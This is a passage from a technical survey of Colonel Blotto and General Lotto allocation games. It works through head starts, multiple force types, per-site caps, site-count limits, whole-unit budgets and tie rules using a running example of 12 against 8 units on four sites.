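Red would also win one site on average if its units were worth 3/4 of Blue's everywhere, the average of the four rates. But a modeller who used this average to find Blue's strategy would get the wrong one. Blue would draw its amount at each site from 0 to 6, and Red could then win 1⅓ sites on average by attacking only sites 1 and 2.

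### Forces already in place

If Blue has a head start of p_i units at site i and each Red unit there is worth q_i Blue units, Red needs more than p_i/q_i units to win the site even when Blue adds none. Vu and Loiseau show that Red therefore sends either nothing or at least that many. Blue sometimes sends nothing and relies on its head start. If the head start is large enough, neither player sends anything.

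Suppose Blue has 12 units in total but has already placed one at each of four equal sites, and Red knows this. Blue has 8 units left to allocate against Red's 8. If budgets need to hold only on average, the equilibrium is as follows:

- Blue adds nothing to a site 17% of the time and otherwise adds up to 4.83 units.
- Red stays away from a site 41% of the time and otherwise sends between 1 and 5.83 units.

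Blue expects to win 2.63 sites, compared with 2.67 if it could allocate all 12 units in secret, so committing a third of its force in advance reduces its expected wins only slightly here.

A player can lose more expected payoff when it commits more of its force in advance. In one of Vu and Loiseau's numerical experiments, two players with 10 units each contest three sites worth 1 each and one worth 5. One player places part of its force in advance, and its expected payoff falls from 4 as that part grows. If that part is large, the player does better to put all of it at the most valuable site than to spread it evenly.

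Head starts also cannot always make up for ineffective forces. In another experiment, two players with equal budgets contest four equal sites. One player's units are five or ten times as effective as the opponent's at two sites, and the opponent has the same advantage at the other two. Giving the first player a head start of more than 2 units at every site hardly helps, because that player is already sure of winning the first two sites and remains too weak at the others.

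Vu and Loiseau prove that equilibrium distributions for the Lotto game exist for any effectiveness rates and head starts. They obtain exact Blotto equilibria when all sites are alike or fall into large enough groups of similar sites. For other games, they approximate an equilibrium by drawing the force for each site independently and then scaling the draws to fit the budget. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the approximation error as a share of the total value shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of sites.

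### Several types of force

Using effectiveness rates means assuming that a player can make up any shortage of force with more of the same type. In *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games*, Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden (2025) study players with several types of force, such as a network defender who needs different tools against malware and social engineering.

In the simpler of the two models, each type of force has a weight, and the player with the larger weighted total at a site wins it. The solution is the same as with a single type of force, with each player's overall weighted total as the budget.

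In the other model, Blue must at least match Red in every type to hold a site, while Red needs to exceed Blue in only one. If X_t and Y_t are the budgets for type t, the result depends on

α = Y_1/X_1 + Y_2/X_2 + … + Y_T/X_T,

where T is the number of types. Blue's share of the total value is 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) otherwise.

Suppose Blue has 12 units of each of two types and Red has 8 of each. Then α is 4/3, and Blue expects to win only 1.5 of four equal sites, compared with 2⅔ if there were only one type. Although Blue has more of both types, it must play like the weaker side and abandon each site a quarter of the time. At the sites it contests, it sends both types in equal amounts. Red contests every site but sends only one type to each. Blue would need 24 units of each type to raise its expected wins back to 2⅔ sites.

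Paarporn and colleagues also let the players buy their forces before the contest. In equilibrium both players spend the same amount, and the mix of types Blue buys depends only on Red's prices. If there are two types and both players pay the same prices, each spends a quarter of the sites' total value. Blue wins a quarter of the value, so it only breaks even, and Red wins the rest.

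## Adding caps and limits on the number of sites

The solutions so far let a player send its whole budget to one site or spread it over all of them. A real force may be able to do neither if a narrow road limits how much can reach one place and its small staff can run only two operations at once. A cap on the forces sent to each site models the first restriction, and a limit on the number of sites models the second.

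### A cap on the weaker side

The General Lotto game, in which players only have to meet their budgets on average, again gives the simplest formulas. Suppose there are n equal sites and Red can send at most c units to each. Let a = X/n and b = Y/n be the players' average forces per site, where a ≥ b, and let Blue win ties. Red's share of the sites depends on the cap as follows.

| Red's cap c | Red's share of the sites |
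|---|---|
| 2a or more | b/(2a) |
| Between the larger of a and 2b, and 2a | 2b(c − a)/c² |
| Between a and 2b | 1 − a/c |
| a or less | 0 |

In the first row the cap has no effect, because Red never sends more than 2a to a site even without one. In the last row Blue has full coverage.

In the second row, Blue would waste any force it sent above c. It therefore sends exactly c with probability 2a/c − 1 and otherwise draws an amount uniformly between 0 and c, for an overall average of a. Red then wins a site with probability 2(c − a)y/c² if it sends y units, so with an average of b units per site it wins at most the share in the table. Red leaves a site empty with probability 1 − 2b/c and otherwise draws uniformly between 0 and c. Blue then wins a site with probability 1 − 2b/c + 2bx/c² if it sends x units, up to c. Because Blue averages a units per site, Red again wins the share in the table,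 so neither side can do better.

In the third row, Red has more force than it can use well. If Red draws uniformly between 0 and c at every site, it uses c/2 per site on average, which is less than b. If Blue then sends x units to a site, it wins there with probability x/c, which averages a/c across sites. Blue can guarantee a/c by sending c units to each site with probability a/c and nothing otherwise, since Red can then win only where Blue sends nothing.

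*The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2024) proves these formulas for a contest at a single site. It studies a player with a sensor that shows whether the opponent's force is above some threshold. If the force is not above the threshold, the player is in the same position as one whose opponent has a cap. In the paper's example, a player with 10 units against an opponent with 7 wins 65% of the time without the sensor and 73% with a sensor set at 13 units.

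The next table applies the formulas to the running example, where a is 3 and b is 2. The last column gives the values when each player must stay within its budget on every draw.

| Red's cap | Blue's expected sites, budgets on average | Blue's expected sites, fixed budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.1 | 3.87 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

A cap of 5 units per site barely hurts Red, although without the cap Red would send more than 5 units to a given site one time in nine. Red adapts by sending smaller forces and contesting each site four times in five instead of two times in three. Lower caps hurt Red much more.

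### Keeping the budgets fixed

With fixed budgets, the Lotto value still holds if each player can combine its distributions across sites without ever exceeding its budget. At a cap of 4, for example, Blue sends 4 units to each of three random sites and leaves the fourth empty. Red cannot beat 4 units, so it wins at most one site. Red draws u uniformly between 0 and 4, sends u to one site and 4 − u to another, and does the same for the other two sites with a new draw. Each of Blue's units then adds at most a quarter to its chance of winning a site, so its 12 units win at most three sites on average, and the value is exactly 3.

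At a cap of 5, Red should leave each site empty a fifth of the time and otherwise send a uniform amount between 0 and 5. The following rule does this with exactly 8 units:

- With probability 4/5, Red draws t uniformly between 0 and 1 and sends 5t, 3 − 3t and 5 − 2t to three random sites, in random order.
- With probability 1/5, Red draws s and t independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and sends 5s, 5 − 5s, 3t and 3 − 3t to the four sites, in random order.

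Blue can make its own draw from Red's rule and send 5 minus the drawn amount to each site, which uses 20 − 8 = 12 units. Blue then has 5 units at a site whenever the draw leaves that site empty, so each amount has the right probability. Both players can therefore guarantee their Lotto payoffs, and 2.72 is also the value with fixed budgets.

This trick gives a general test for caps in the second row of the formula table. Blue's shortfall at a site, c − x, is either zero or uniform between 0 and c, just like Red's force. As the previous section explained, such amounts can be made to add up to the same total every time if and only if that total is at least c. Red's total is Y and Blue's total shortfall is nc − X. The Lotto value therefore holds with fixed budgets if c is at most Y and at least X/(n − 1). In the example, every cap from 4 to 6 meets both conditions.

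Statisticians call such a combination a joint mix. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015) gives sufficient conditions for one to exist when the distributions have decreasing densities. According to *Current Open Questions in Complete Mixability* (2014), the proofs of several recent results rely on combinatorics and on splitting the distributions into discrete pieces. A player may therefore know that a joint mix exists without having a simple rule for drawing from it.

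With fixed budgets, the Lotto value no longer holds when Red's cap is just above the full-coverage threshold. Suppose the cap is 3.1. In the Lotto game, Blue can cover all four sites with 3.1 units each most of the time and only three otherwise, for an average of 3.87 sites. With a fixed budget, Blue can never cover all four, because that would take 12.4 units. Its best strategy is to send 3.1, 3.1, 3.1 and 2.7 units to the sites in random order. Red needs more than 2.7 units to win the weak site and can send that much to only two sites, so it wins at most half the time. Red can guarantee an average of half a site by sending 3.1 units to each of two random sites, since Blue always has less than 3.1 somewhere.

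Blue's value with fixed budgets therefore drops from 4 to 3.5 as soon as the cap exceeds 3, while the Lotto value falls gradually. For caps between 3 and 4, the Lotto value of 12/c is only an upper limit on what Blue can expect, because Red can always play its uniform amounts in pairs. If Blue slightly underestimates Red's cap, it could lose half a site.

A fixed budget is itself a cap, since Red can never send more than Y to a site. Setting c = Y in the second row and multiplying by n gives

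2 − 2X/(nY)

sites for Red. This is Roberson's value for fixed budgets when Y/X is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n. A modeller who uses the Lotto game for a weak Red should therefore add Red's budget as a cap. If Red has 3.5 units against 12, the cap lowers its Lotto value from 0.58 of a site to 0.29, much closer to the fixed-budget value of 0.33. If Red has 3 units, the cap lowers the value from 0.5 to zero, which is correct.

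### Caps on Blue and the tie rule

When both players have caps, only the lower one matters. If Red's cap is lower, Blue never needs to send more than Red's cap, because Blue wins ties. If Blue's cap is lower, Red never needs to send more than slightly above it.

Suppose only Blue has a cap, of c units per site, with c between b and 2a. Blue can choose its force at each site uniformly at random between 0 and c, leaving some force unused. Each unit Red sends to a site then adds at most 1/c to Red's chance of winning it, so Blue's share is at least 1 − b/c. Red can hold Blue to almost exactly this share by sending just over c units to a site as often as its budget allows and nothing otherwise. The theorem by Díaz-García and colleagues gives a different formula for part of this range, but a lemma in the same paper gives 1 − b/c.

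In the example, a cap of 5 on Blue lowers Blue's expected number of sites from 2.67 to 2.4, while the same cap on Red raises Blue's expected number only to 2.72. A cap hurts a player more when the opponent can exceed the cap than when the opponent can only match it.

If both players have the same cap, which player the cap hurts depends on the tie rule. Hart solves a version he calls Captain Lotto, which uses a net score in which ties count for neither side and allows each player a separate cap. When the caps are equal, they do not change the value of the game. Blue's net score is 1 − b/a, or one third in the example, which is a share of two thirds. The next table compares this with the other tie rules when budgets hold on average.

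| Cap on both players | Blue's sites if Blue wins ties | If the players split ties | If Red wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 2.72 | 2.67 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

The middle column stays the same because Red's force earns the same return with a cap as without one. Suppose the cap is 5. Blue sends exactly 5 units to a site a third of the time and otherwise draws uniformly between 0 and 4. Red leaves the site empty a third of the time and otherwise draws from Blue's full distribution. Each unit Red sends, up to 4, adds a sixth to its chance of winning. If Red sends 5, it beats Blue two times in three and ties otherwise. With a tie counted as half a win, that is worth 5/6 of a site, which is still a sixth per unit. Neither player sends between 4 and 5 units, because going up to 5 would turn losses against a force of 5 into ties.

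Equal caps with split ties can change the result when budgets are fixed. At a cap of 3, Red can tie only two of Blue's four sites, so it wins the equivalent of one site, not 1.33. The last column can also understate Blue's result. If Red wins ties at the same cap, it can take two sites with 3 units each, but its remaining 2 units cannot take a third from Blue's (3, 3, 3, 3). Blue therefore keeps two sites, not 1.33.

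When the players' caps differ and ties are split, the player with the higher cap can beat the other's cap by sending slightly more. The game's value is then the same as if that player won all ties, and Szech draws a similar comparison for auctions. But an optimal strategy may not exist, because there is no smallest amount above the lower cap. *Uniqueness of optimal strategies in Captain Lotto games* (2018) confirms that in some cases a player has only strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal.

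### Why a cap can raise total effort

In the games above, unused force is worth nothing, so a cap can only reduce the amount of force used or leave it unchanged. When force has other uses, a cap can make the two sides commit more in total.

As the section on equal sites showed, players in the running example behave as if bidding for each site in an all-pay auction, with a site worth 9 units of force to Blue and 6 to Red. Without a cap, their bids for a site add up to 5 units on average, and Blue wins it two times in three.

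*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) analyzes a cap that applies to both bidders when ties are equally likely to go either way. A cap between 3 and 6 changes neither total bids nor the chances of winning. Below 3, both bidders always bid the cap. A tie is worth 3 units to Red on average, so Red gains by bidding the cap even if Blue does too, and Blue would lose any chance of the prize by bidding less. A cap of 2.9 therefore raises total bids from 5 to 5.8, and only caps below 2.5 reduce the total.

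Without a cap, Blue's ability to bid high discourages Red, which stays out a third of the time. The cap removes this advantage. Red also wins the prize half the time instead of a third, so the average value of the prize to the winner falls from 8 to 7.5. Che and Gale argue that limits on political contributions could increase total contributions in this way. They note that real spending on US congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992 despite contribution limits, but do not treat this as proof because other things changed too.

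Their result depends on the tie rule. Szech lets the contest designer choose both the cap and each bidder's chance of winning a tie. Her formulas give the following totals for values of 9 and 6.

| Cap | Who wins ties | Expected total of both bids |
|---|---|---|
| None | Either rule | 5 |
| 5 | Blue | 4.31 |
| 3 | Each half the time | 6 |
| 6 | Red | 7 |
| 3.6 | Red 60% of the time | 7.2 |

The last row is the best the designer can do. Both bidders always bid 3.6 and break even, because Blue values the prize at 9 and wins it with probability 0.4, while Red values it at 6 and wins it with probability 0.6. With a cap of 6 and ties going to Red, Blue bids as it would without a cap, but Red bids 6 whenever it would otherwise have stayed out. As Blue's value for the prize grows, the best total approaches four times the total without a cap.

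When ties go to Blue, a cap lowers the total, as most people would expect. Blue replaces bids above the cap with bids at the cap, and Red stays out more often. The running example also awards ties to Blue, so Che and Gale's result may not apply to it.

Unequal caps can have a similar effect to the tie rule. Hart finds that unequal caps may raise total bids significantly. He reduces the auction to a simpler game in which each bidder chooses how much to spend on average, then uses the Captain Lotto solution to find the chance of winning. Szech notes that Hart's best unequal caps lead to essentially the same bids as a cap of 6 with ties to Red.

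Two further results limit how widely Che and Gale's finding applies. Their *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply* (2006), which responds to a comment by Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein, reports that a cap has no effect if it is not rigid, meaning that exceeding it raises the cost of lobbying only gradually. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) considers a politician who prefers one lobbyist's position. In that model, a cap always helps the preferred lobbyist, and tightening a binding cap always reduces total contributions.

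### Limits on the number of sites

A limit on the number of sites Red can contest lets Red concentrate its force but keeps Red from spreading it more widely. In the running example, a limit of three does not hurt Red, because Red never contests more than three sites at once under its equilibrium rule for fixed budgets, but lower limits help Blue.

| Sites Red can contest at once | Blue's expected sites, fixed budgets | Blue's expected sites, budgets on average |
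|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 3.19 |

With a limit of two, Red picks two random sites and splits its 8 units between them at a random point. If Blue sends x units to a site, where x is at most 8, it wins that site with probability 1/2 + x/16, so its 12 units win at most 2.75 sites on average. Blue can guarantee this number by leaving one random site empty, drawing t uniformly between 0 and 1, and sending

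8t, 4 − 4t and 8 − 4t

to the other three in random order. Each of Red's two attacks then succeeds with probability 1/4 + 3y/32, where y is the force it uses, for a total of at most 1.25 sites.

If Red can attack only one site and has a fixed budget, it can do no better than the rule from the first section, which sends all 8 units to a random site and wins three times in four. If budgets only have to hold on average, Red can win slightly more often by varying the size of its attack between 0 and 16 units.

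For n equal sites and a limit of K, the same reasoning gives Red

K − K²X/(2nY)

sites on average in the Lotto game, as long as K is no more than nY/X. That ratio is the average number of sites Red would contest without a limit, 2⅔ in the example. A higher limit has no effect. A weak player, which contests few sites anyway, therefore loses little from a site-count limit when budgets hold only on average.

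Together, a cap and a site-count limit can reduce Red's expected wins far more than either does alone. Red expects to win one site with a cap of 4, and 1.25 sites with a limit of two sites. With both, it expects to win only half a site, because the site-count limit stops it from making up for smaller attacks with more of them. Blue can hold Red to that by sending 4 units to each of three random sites, since Red's two attacks then include the empty site only half the time. Red can guarantee an average of half a site by sending 4 units to each of two random sites.

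### One target among sites of unequal value

In *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) study a Lotto game in which Red can send force to only one site at a time, while Blue can defend any number of sites. They give the example of defence planners whose fronts are too far apart to deploy to at the same time. Their model also covers a player who must commit more than half of its available force to any site it enters.

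The sites have different values, which add up to 1. Paarporn and Marden calculate a lower bound on what Blue can guarantee and an upper bound on what Red can hold Blue to. This solves the game only partly, because the bounds give its exact value only if they meet.

For the lower bound, Blue gives a fraction α_i of its budget X to site i on average. If Red attacks that site with Y units on average, the two sides play a single-site Lotto game with budgets α_iX and Y. Blue's expected loss there is v_iY/(2α_iX) if α_iX is at least Y, and v_i(1 − α_iX/(2Y)) otherwise. Blue then chooses the fractions that minimize its largest expected loss.

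For the upper bound, Red attacks site i with probability p_i and uses the same distribution of amounts at every site. A unit of Blue's force then saves the most value where v_ip_i is largest. Red therefore makes v_ip_i equal at every site it might attack, so that Blue has no obvious place to concentrate. To choose these sites, Red compares the most valuable site alone, the top two, and so on, and picks the group that gives the best bound.

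This is why a weak attacker may attack the least valuable site most often. With three sites worth 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and a budget of 0.1 against Blue's 1, Red makes 55% of its attacks on the least valuable site and only 18% on the most valuable. Because its attacks are equally strong everywhere, Red can make v_ip_i equal across the sites only by attacking less valuable ones more often. With a budget of 1, Red drops the third site and attacks the first two with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. With a budget of 2, it always attacks the most valuable site.

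When the number of sites Red can attack is limited and both sides have a budget of 1, the published upper and lower bounds for Blue are both 0.70, compared with 0.50 if Red can attack any number of sites. When Red has a budget of 2, both bounds are 0.625, compared with 0.25.

However, the proof of the lower bound assumes that Red's average attack is Y at every site it might choose. The model's budget requires only that Red's overall average be at most Y, so Red can send less to one site and more to another. When both budgets are 1, Blue's proposed strategy defends site 1 four times in five and site 2 one time in five, with amounts between 0 and 2. Red can toss a coin and send either 2 units to site 1, which always wins, or a tiny amount to site 2, which wins four times in five. Red then uses about 1 unit on average and expects a value of 0.38, above the 0.30 that the bound allows.

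The correct value for an overall average is 0.683. Red attacks site 1 with probability 0.6, using up to 2.57 units, and site 2 with probability 0.4, using up to 1.14. Each unit of Blue's force saves about 0.117 at either site. Blue draws from the same ranges but leaves site 1 empty 40% of the time, site 2 60% of the time, and site 3 always. Red therefore wins at most 0.2 + 0.117y by attacking any site with y units, or at most 0.317 on average.

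For any site values and a limit of K sites, Red's expected winnings in this version are the maximum of

Σ v_ig_i − (X/(2Y)) Σ v_ig_i²,

where g_i is the probability of attacking site i, no g_i exceeds 1, and together they add up to at most K. Red draws each amount uniformly from a range proportional to v_ig_i. The next table compares Blue's results under the different assumptions when its budget is 1.

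| Red's budget | No site limit, budgets on average | One site, published bounds | One site, overall average | One site, fixed budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.950 | 0.950 to 0.959 | 0.950 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.879 to 0.898 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.796 to 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.617 | 0.500 |

If Red can vary its attacks freely, it no longer prefers low-value sites, and the limit does not hurt it at budgets of 0.10 and 0.25. At those budgets, it can attack the three sites equally often and use larger forces at the more valuable ones. At a budget of 0.50, it attacks the most valuable site most often, with probability 0.41, and the least valuable with probability 0.23.

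With fixed budgets, Red again prefers less valuable sites, because it sends its whole budget to whichever site it attacks. If Red has 0.5 units, Blue can fully cover two of the three sites. Red attacks the least valuable site with probability 6/11, the middle one with 3/11 and the most valuable with 2/11. Whichever site Blue leaves open, Red wins 1/11 of the total value on average.

Paarporn and Marden also ran simulations in which Red can attack two of the three sites. Blue's guarantee was at least as high as without a limit, but no higher than against a one-site attacker. When Red had a large budget, the two-site limit still helped Blue noticeably, though less than a one-site limit did. They derived these bounds in a similar way, so the same caution applies to the exact numbers. At equal budgets, the formula above gives Blue 0.545 against a two-site attacker, so a second target restores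 about three quarters of what Red loses under the one-site limit.

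## Solving the game when forces come in whole units

When forces come in whole units, ties are common, and the solution depends on whether Blue can divide its units evenly among the sites and whether each budget is odd or even. In this section, a tied site counts as zero for both sides unless stated otherwise. Payoffs are net scores.

### From Blotto to Lotto

Hart's *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* (2008) uses two simpler games to solve many whole-unit games with equal sites, including every game with equal budgets. In the first, Colonel Lotto, each player divides its units into one pile per site, and the two players' piles are matched at random. This game has the same value as Colonel Blotto because a Blotto player can assign its piles to sites at random, which makes the opponent's choice of sites irrelevant. Colonel Lotto also has far fewer strategies. In the running example,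 it reduces Blue's 455 allocations to 34 sets of piles and Red's 165 to 15. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński's *Efficient Method for Finding Optimal Strategies in Chopstick Auctions* extends this reduction to contests in which the payoff is not simply the sum of the sites won.

The second game is General Lotto in whole units, where each player decides only how often to use each whole number. A solution of this game also solves the Blotto game if both players can produce their frequencies from allocations that use exactly their budgets.

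Whether they can do so depends partly on parity. When Blue is stronger and its average per site is a whole number m, its only optimal Lotto strategy is to use the odd numbers 1, 3, …, 2m − 1 equally often. A sum of odd numbers is odd exactly when there is an odd number of them, so Blue can build this strategy only if its budget and the number of sites are both even or both odd. Hart proved that this condition is also sufficient. With an even number of sites, Blue uses pairs of odd numbers that add up to 2m. With 9 units on three sites, it sends 1, 3 and 5 in random order.

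### Twelve units against eight

In the running example m is 3, so Blue should use 1, 3 and 5 equally often. It draws (1, 5), (3, 3) or (5, 1) with equal probability for one pair of sites and does the same for the other pair.

If Red sends nothing to a site, it always loses there and scores −1. Sending one unit raises the score to −2/3, because Red ties when Blue has sent 1. A second unit turns that tie into a win and raises the score to −1/3. Each further unit, up to the sixth, adds another third by turning a loss into a tie or a tie into a win. Red's 8 units therefore add at most 8/3 to a starting total of −4, so Red scores at most −4/3 over the four sites. Blue's net score thus averages at least 1/3 per site, whatever Red does.

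Red can hold Blue to exactly 1/3 per site by using even numbers. It sends 6, 2, 0 and 0 units two times in three and 4, 4, 0 and 0 the rest of the time, assigning these numbers to the sites at random. If Blue sends x units to a site, with x from 1 to 7, it scores (x − 1)/6 there on average. If it sends none, or more than 7, it scores less than this formula gives. Blue's 12 units therefore earn at most (12 − 4)/6 = 4/3 over the four sites, or 1/3 per site.

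The value is the same as with divisible force. Blue and Red never tie in this equilibrium, since Blue sends only odd numbers and Red only even ones. If Blue used 0, 2, 4 and 6 equally often instead, it would guarantee only 1/4, because it would often tie at sites that Red left empty.

Dziubiński proves that the value is 1 − Y/X whenever Blue can build the odd-number strategy and Red has at least 2X/n − 2 units. With 12 Blue units and four sites, the formula holds whenever Red has at least 4 units. It matches the value for divisible forces only when Red has at least 6, although Dziubiński describes the two as equal. Against 5 units Blue gets 0.583 instead of 0.6, and against 4 it gets 0.667 instead of 0.75. With divisible forces, Blue can beat 4 units at a site by sending slightly more than 4, but in whole units it must send 5.

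Blue can also lose value when parity rules out the odd-number strategy. Suppose Blue has 6 units and Red has 5 on three sites. Three odd numbers cannot add up to 6, so Blue's best strategy is to send 3, 2 and 1 with probability 2/3 and 3, 3 and 0 with probability 1/3. Red's is to send 3, 2 and 0 with probability 2/3 and 4, 1 and 0 with probability 1/3. Both sides assign these numbers to the sites at random. The value is 4/27, or about 0.148, compared with 1/6 if forces were divisible.

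### Why a remainder helps Red

Now give Blue a thirteenth unit on the original four sites. Its average is 3.25 units per site, and it can no longer divide its force evenly. Let m be X/n rounded down and R the remainder. When R is not zero and Red has an even budget between 2m and nm, Dziubiński's formula for the value can be written as

1 − (Y/n) × [(1 − R/n)/m + (R/n)/(m + 1)].

For 13 against 8, this gives 3/8, compared with 5/13 for divisible force. Between 12 and 16, the nearest budgets that Blue can divide evenly, the formula's value follows a straight line, while the value for divisible force follows a curve above it.

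| Blue's units against Red's 8 | Whole-unit value | Divisible value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 13 | 0.375 | 0.385 |
| 14 | 0.417 | 0.429 |
| 15 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| 16 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The line is straight because Red can use the same strategy at all five budgets. Against Red's even numbers, each extra unit adds at most a sixth of a point to Blue's total, so 13 units earn at most (13 − 4)/6 = 1.5 over the four sites, or 3/8 per site. If forces were divisible, Blue would use a thirteenth unit to widen its range from 0–6 to 0–6.5, and Red would have to adjust. With whole units, Blue cannot widen its range by half a unit, so Red can keep the same strategy.

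Blue can reach 3/8 by playing its 12-unit strategy and adding the last unit to a random site. The first unit Red sends to a site then adds 1/4 to Red's score there, and each of the next five adds 1/3. A seventh unit adds much less, so Red does best to divide its 8 units between two sites. Red's total is at most −4 + 2 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/3 = −1.5.

This simple rule is not optimal against every budget. If Red has 10 units, the rule guarantees Blue only 0.208, although the value of the game is 0.219. Blue can instead send 6, 5, 1 and 1 half the time, 5, 4, 3 and 1 a quarter of the time, and 4, 3, 3 and 3 otherwise, always in random order. This rule is optimal against any even Red budget from 6 to 12, and uses one of the optimal Lotto distributions that Dziubiński lists.

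Remainders matter less when there are more units per site. Blue's loss is at most Y/X divided by 4m(m + 1), so with ten units per site (m = 10) it is at most 1/440 of Y/X. With that many units, a modeller who needs only the value of the game can safely use the divisible formula for budgets in this range.

### Odd budgets for Red

When Blue has a remainder and Red has no more than nm units, Red's only optimal Lotto strategy uses only even numbers. If Red has 9 units to divide among four sites, it cannot follow this strategy, because at least one site, or a quarter of the total, must get an odd number.

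Dziubiński adds this requirement to the General Lotto game and solves the resulting game. Blue chooses its frequencies so that every odd amount scores slightly less for Red than one would expect from the even amounts on either side. For 13 against 9, Blue's value is 29/96, or 0.302, compared with 0.297 if Red could use only even numbers. It would be 0.308 with divisible force, so in this case the remainder lowers Blue's value by more than Red's odd budget raises it.

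Dziubiński's printed formula for odd budgets gives 5/16 here, which is too high because it uses the larger of R and n − R instead of the smaller. His own strategy for Blue guarantees Blue at least 29/96, and his strategy for the opponent holds Blue to at most 29/96, so the value is 29/96.

### Which budgets have a solution

The next table shows which cases these results cover when there are three or more equal sites and dividing Blue's units among them leaves a remainder. In the example, Blue has 103 units for ten sites, so m is 10.

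| Red's budget | In the example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Less than m | 1 to 9 | Blue wins every site |
| Exactly m | 10 | Published formula unreliable |
| Above m, below 2m | 11 to 19 | Open |
| 2m to nm, even | 20 to 100 | Solved with General Lotto |
| Above 2m, up to nm, odd | 21 to 99 | Solved with the constrained game |
| Above nm | 101 to 103 | Solved by Hart |

The second row is unreliable because Dziubiński's formula can give too low a value, as it did in the earlier case of 12 units against 3. If Blue's units divide evenly among the sites, the open range ends slightly earlier, at 2m − 2. With 12 units on four sites, no budget falls in that range.

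Games with three sites have six further gaps, such as 7 units against 5. In each, Blue has 7, 13 or 19 units and Red has a particular odd number. Dziubiński's theorems also leave out games with an odd number of sites in which Blue's average per site is an even whole number, as in the example of 6 against 5.

These are gaps in the formulas only. A computer can still solve any particular game of moderate size.

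### Two sites

With only two sites, Liang and colleagues found the value for all whole-unit budgets. Let d be the difference between the budgets, and let k be the larger budget X divided by d, rounded down. If d is at least 2, the value is usually 1/k, the same as in Gross and Wagner's divisible game. If Blue has 12 units and Red has 8, for example, the value is 1/3. Blue sends 3, 6 or 9 units to the first site with equal probability and the rest to the second. For any allocation Red chooses, one of these three wins both sites.

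The exception is when X + 1 is a multiple of d, in which case the value is the average of 1/k and 1/(k + 1). Suppose Blue has 5 units and Red has 3. With divisible force, Blue could toss a coin to choose between (1.75, 3.25) and (3.25, 1.75). Whatever Red did, one of the two would win both sites, so the value would be 1/2. No two whole-unit allocations guarantee this. Blue instead sends 1, 2, 3 or 4 units to the first site with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the value falls to 5/12.

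In this example, being able to divide units helps the stronger side more. The value of the game would rise from 5/12 to 1/2 if only Blue could divide its units, and would fall to 2/5 if only Red could.

When the budgets differ by a single unit, the value is 1/X if X is even and 1/(X + 1) if X is odd. With divisible force, it is always 1/X.

For some budgets, Liang and colleagues give only the conditions that optimal strategies must meet. Dziubiński writes out explicit strategies for two such cases, in which Red has exactly half of Blue's budget or, if that budget is odd, half rounded down.

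### Other tie rules

Blue wins ties in the running example, and with whole units this rule changes both the value of the game and the strategies. The next table gives the results for 12 units against 8 on four sites, as the expected number of sites won instead of net scores. With divisible forces, Blue would expect to win 2.67 sites under all three tie rules.

| Tied sites | Amounts Blue uses equally often | Blue's expected sites |
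|---|---|---|
| Go to Blue | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2.86 |
| Are split | 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 |
| Go to Red | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.40 |

In each case Blue chooses its amounts in pairs that add up to 6. If Blue wins ties, it can send nothing to some sites, because it wins any site that both sides leave empty. If Red sends y units to a site, up to 7, it wins that site with probability y/7, so its 8 units win 8/7 sites on average. Red can guarantee this average by leaving each site empty three times in seven and otherwise using the amounts 1 to 6 equally often, which it can do with exactly 8 units.

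A tied site may also go to neither player. In an experiment by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, each player divides 120 units among six sites and scores only the sites where they have strictly more units than their opponent, so the game is no longer constant-sum. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* studies games with equal budgets in which each player gets the same fraction s of a tied site's value, where s can be anything from 0 to 1.

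If the units divide evenly among the sites, both players can use every amount from 0 to 2m equally often, and this is an equilibrium for every s. Each of these amounts is equally likely to tie, so the tie rule doesn't favor any of them. Sending 2m + 1 units doesn't help either, because the extra unit gains at most 1/(2m + 1) of a site by turning a tie into a win, and taking it from another site loses just as much. In the Arad-Rubinstein game m is 20, and each player expects to win 120/41, or 2.93, of the six sites, which is less than half because neither player wins a tied site.

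Other equilibria can have different payoffs. If one player uses only odd amounts and the other only even ones, they never tie, and each wins three sites on average. This is still an equilibrium when a tie is worth less than half a site to each player, because lowering the value of ties never makes deviating more attractive. The same argument applies to the odd and even strategies for 12 against 8. But with equal budgets, the players have to agree on who uses the odd numbers.

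The paper also finds that any allocation sending at most 2m units to each site has positive probability in some equilibrium strategy. For example, suppose both players have 12 units to divide among four sites, and one player's equilibrium strategy includes (6, 0, 0, 6) and (0, 6, 6, 0) with equal probability. Replacing these with (6, 6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 6, 6) leaves the frequencies at every site unchanged, so the new strategy is also an equilibrium strategy. When ties are split, no equilibrium strategy includes an allocation that sends more than 2m units to any site.

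When both players lose tied sites, the paper can rule out only some of the more concentrated allocations. In the Arad-Rubinstein game, an equilibrium strategy never puts everything on one or two sites, but it is unknown whether one can include (60, 30, 30, 0, 0, 0). Discarding weakly dominated allocations doesn't narrow the set, because no allocation in this game has an alternative that does at least as well against every opposing allocation and better against some. If ties are split instead, (115, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) weakly dominates (120, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

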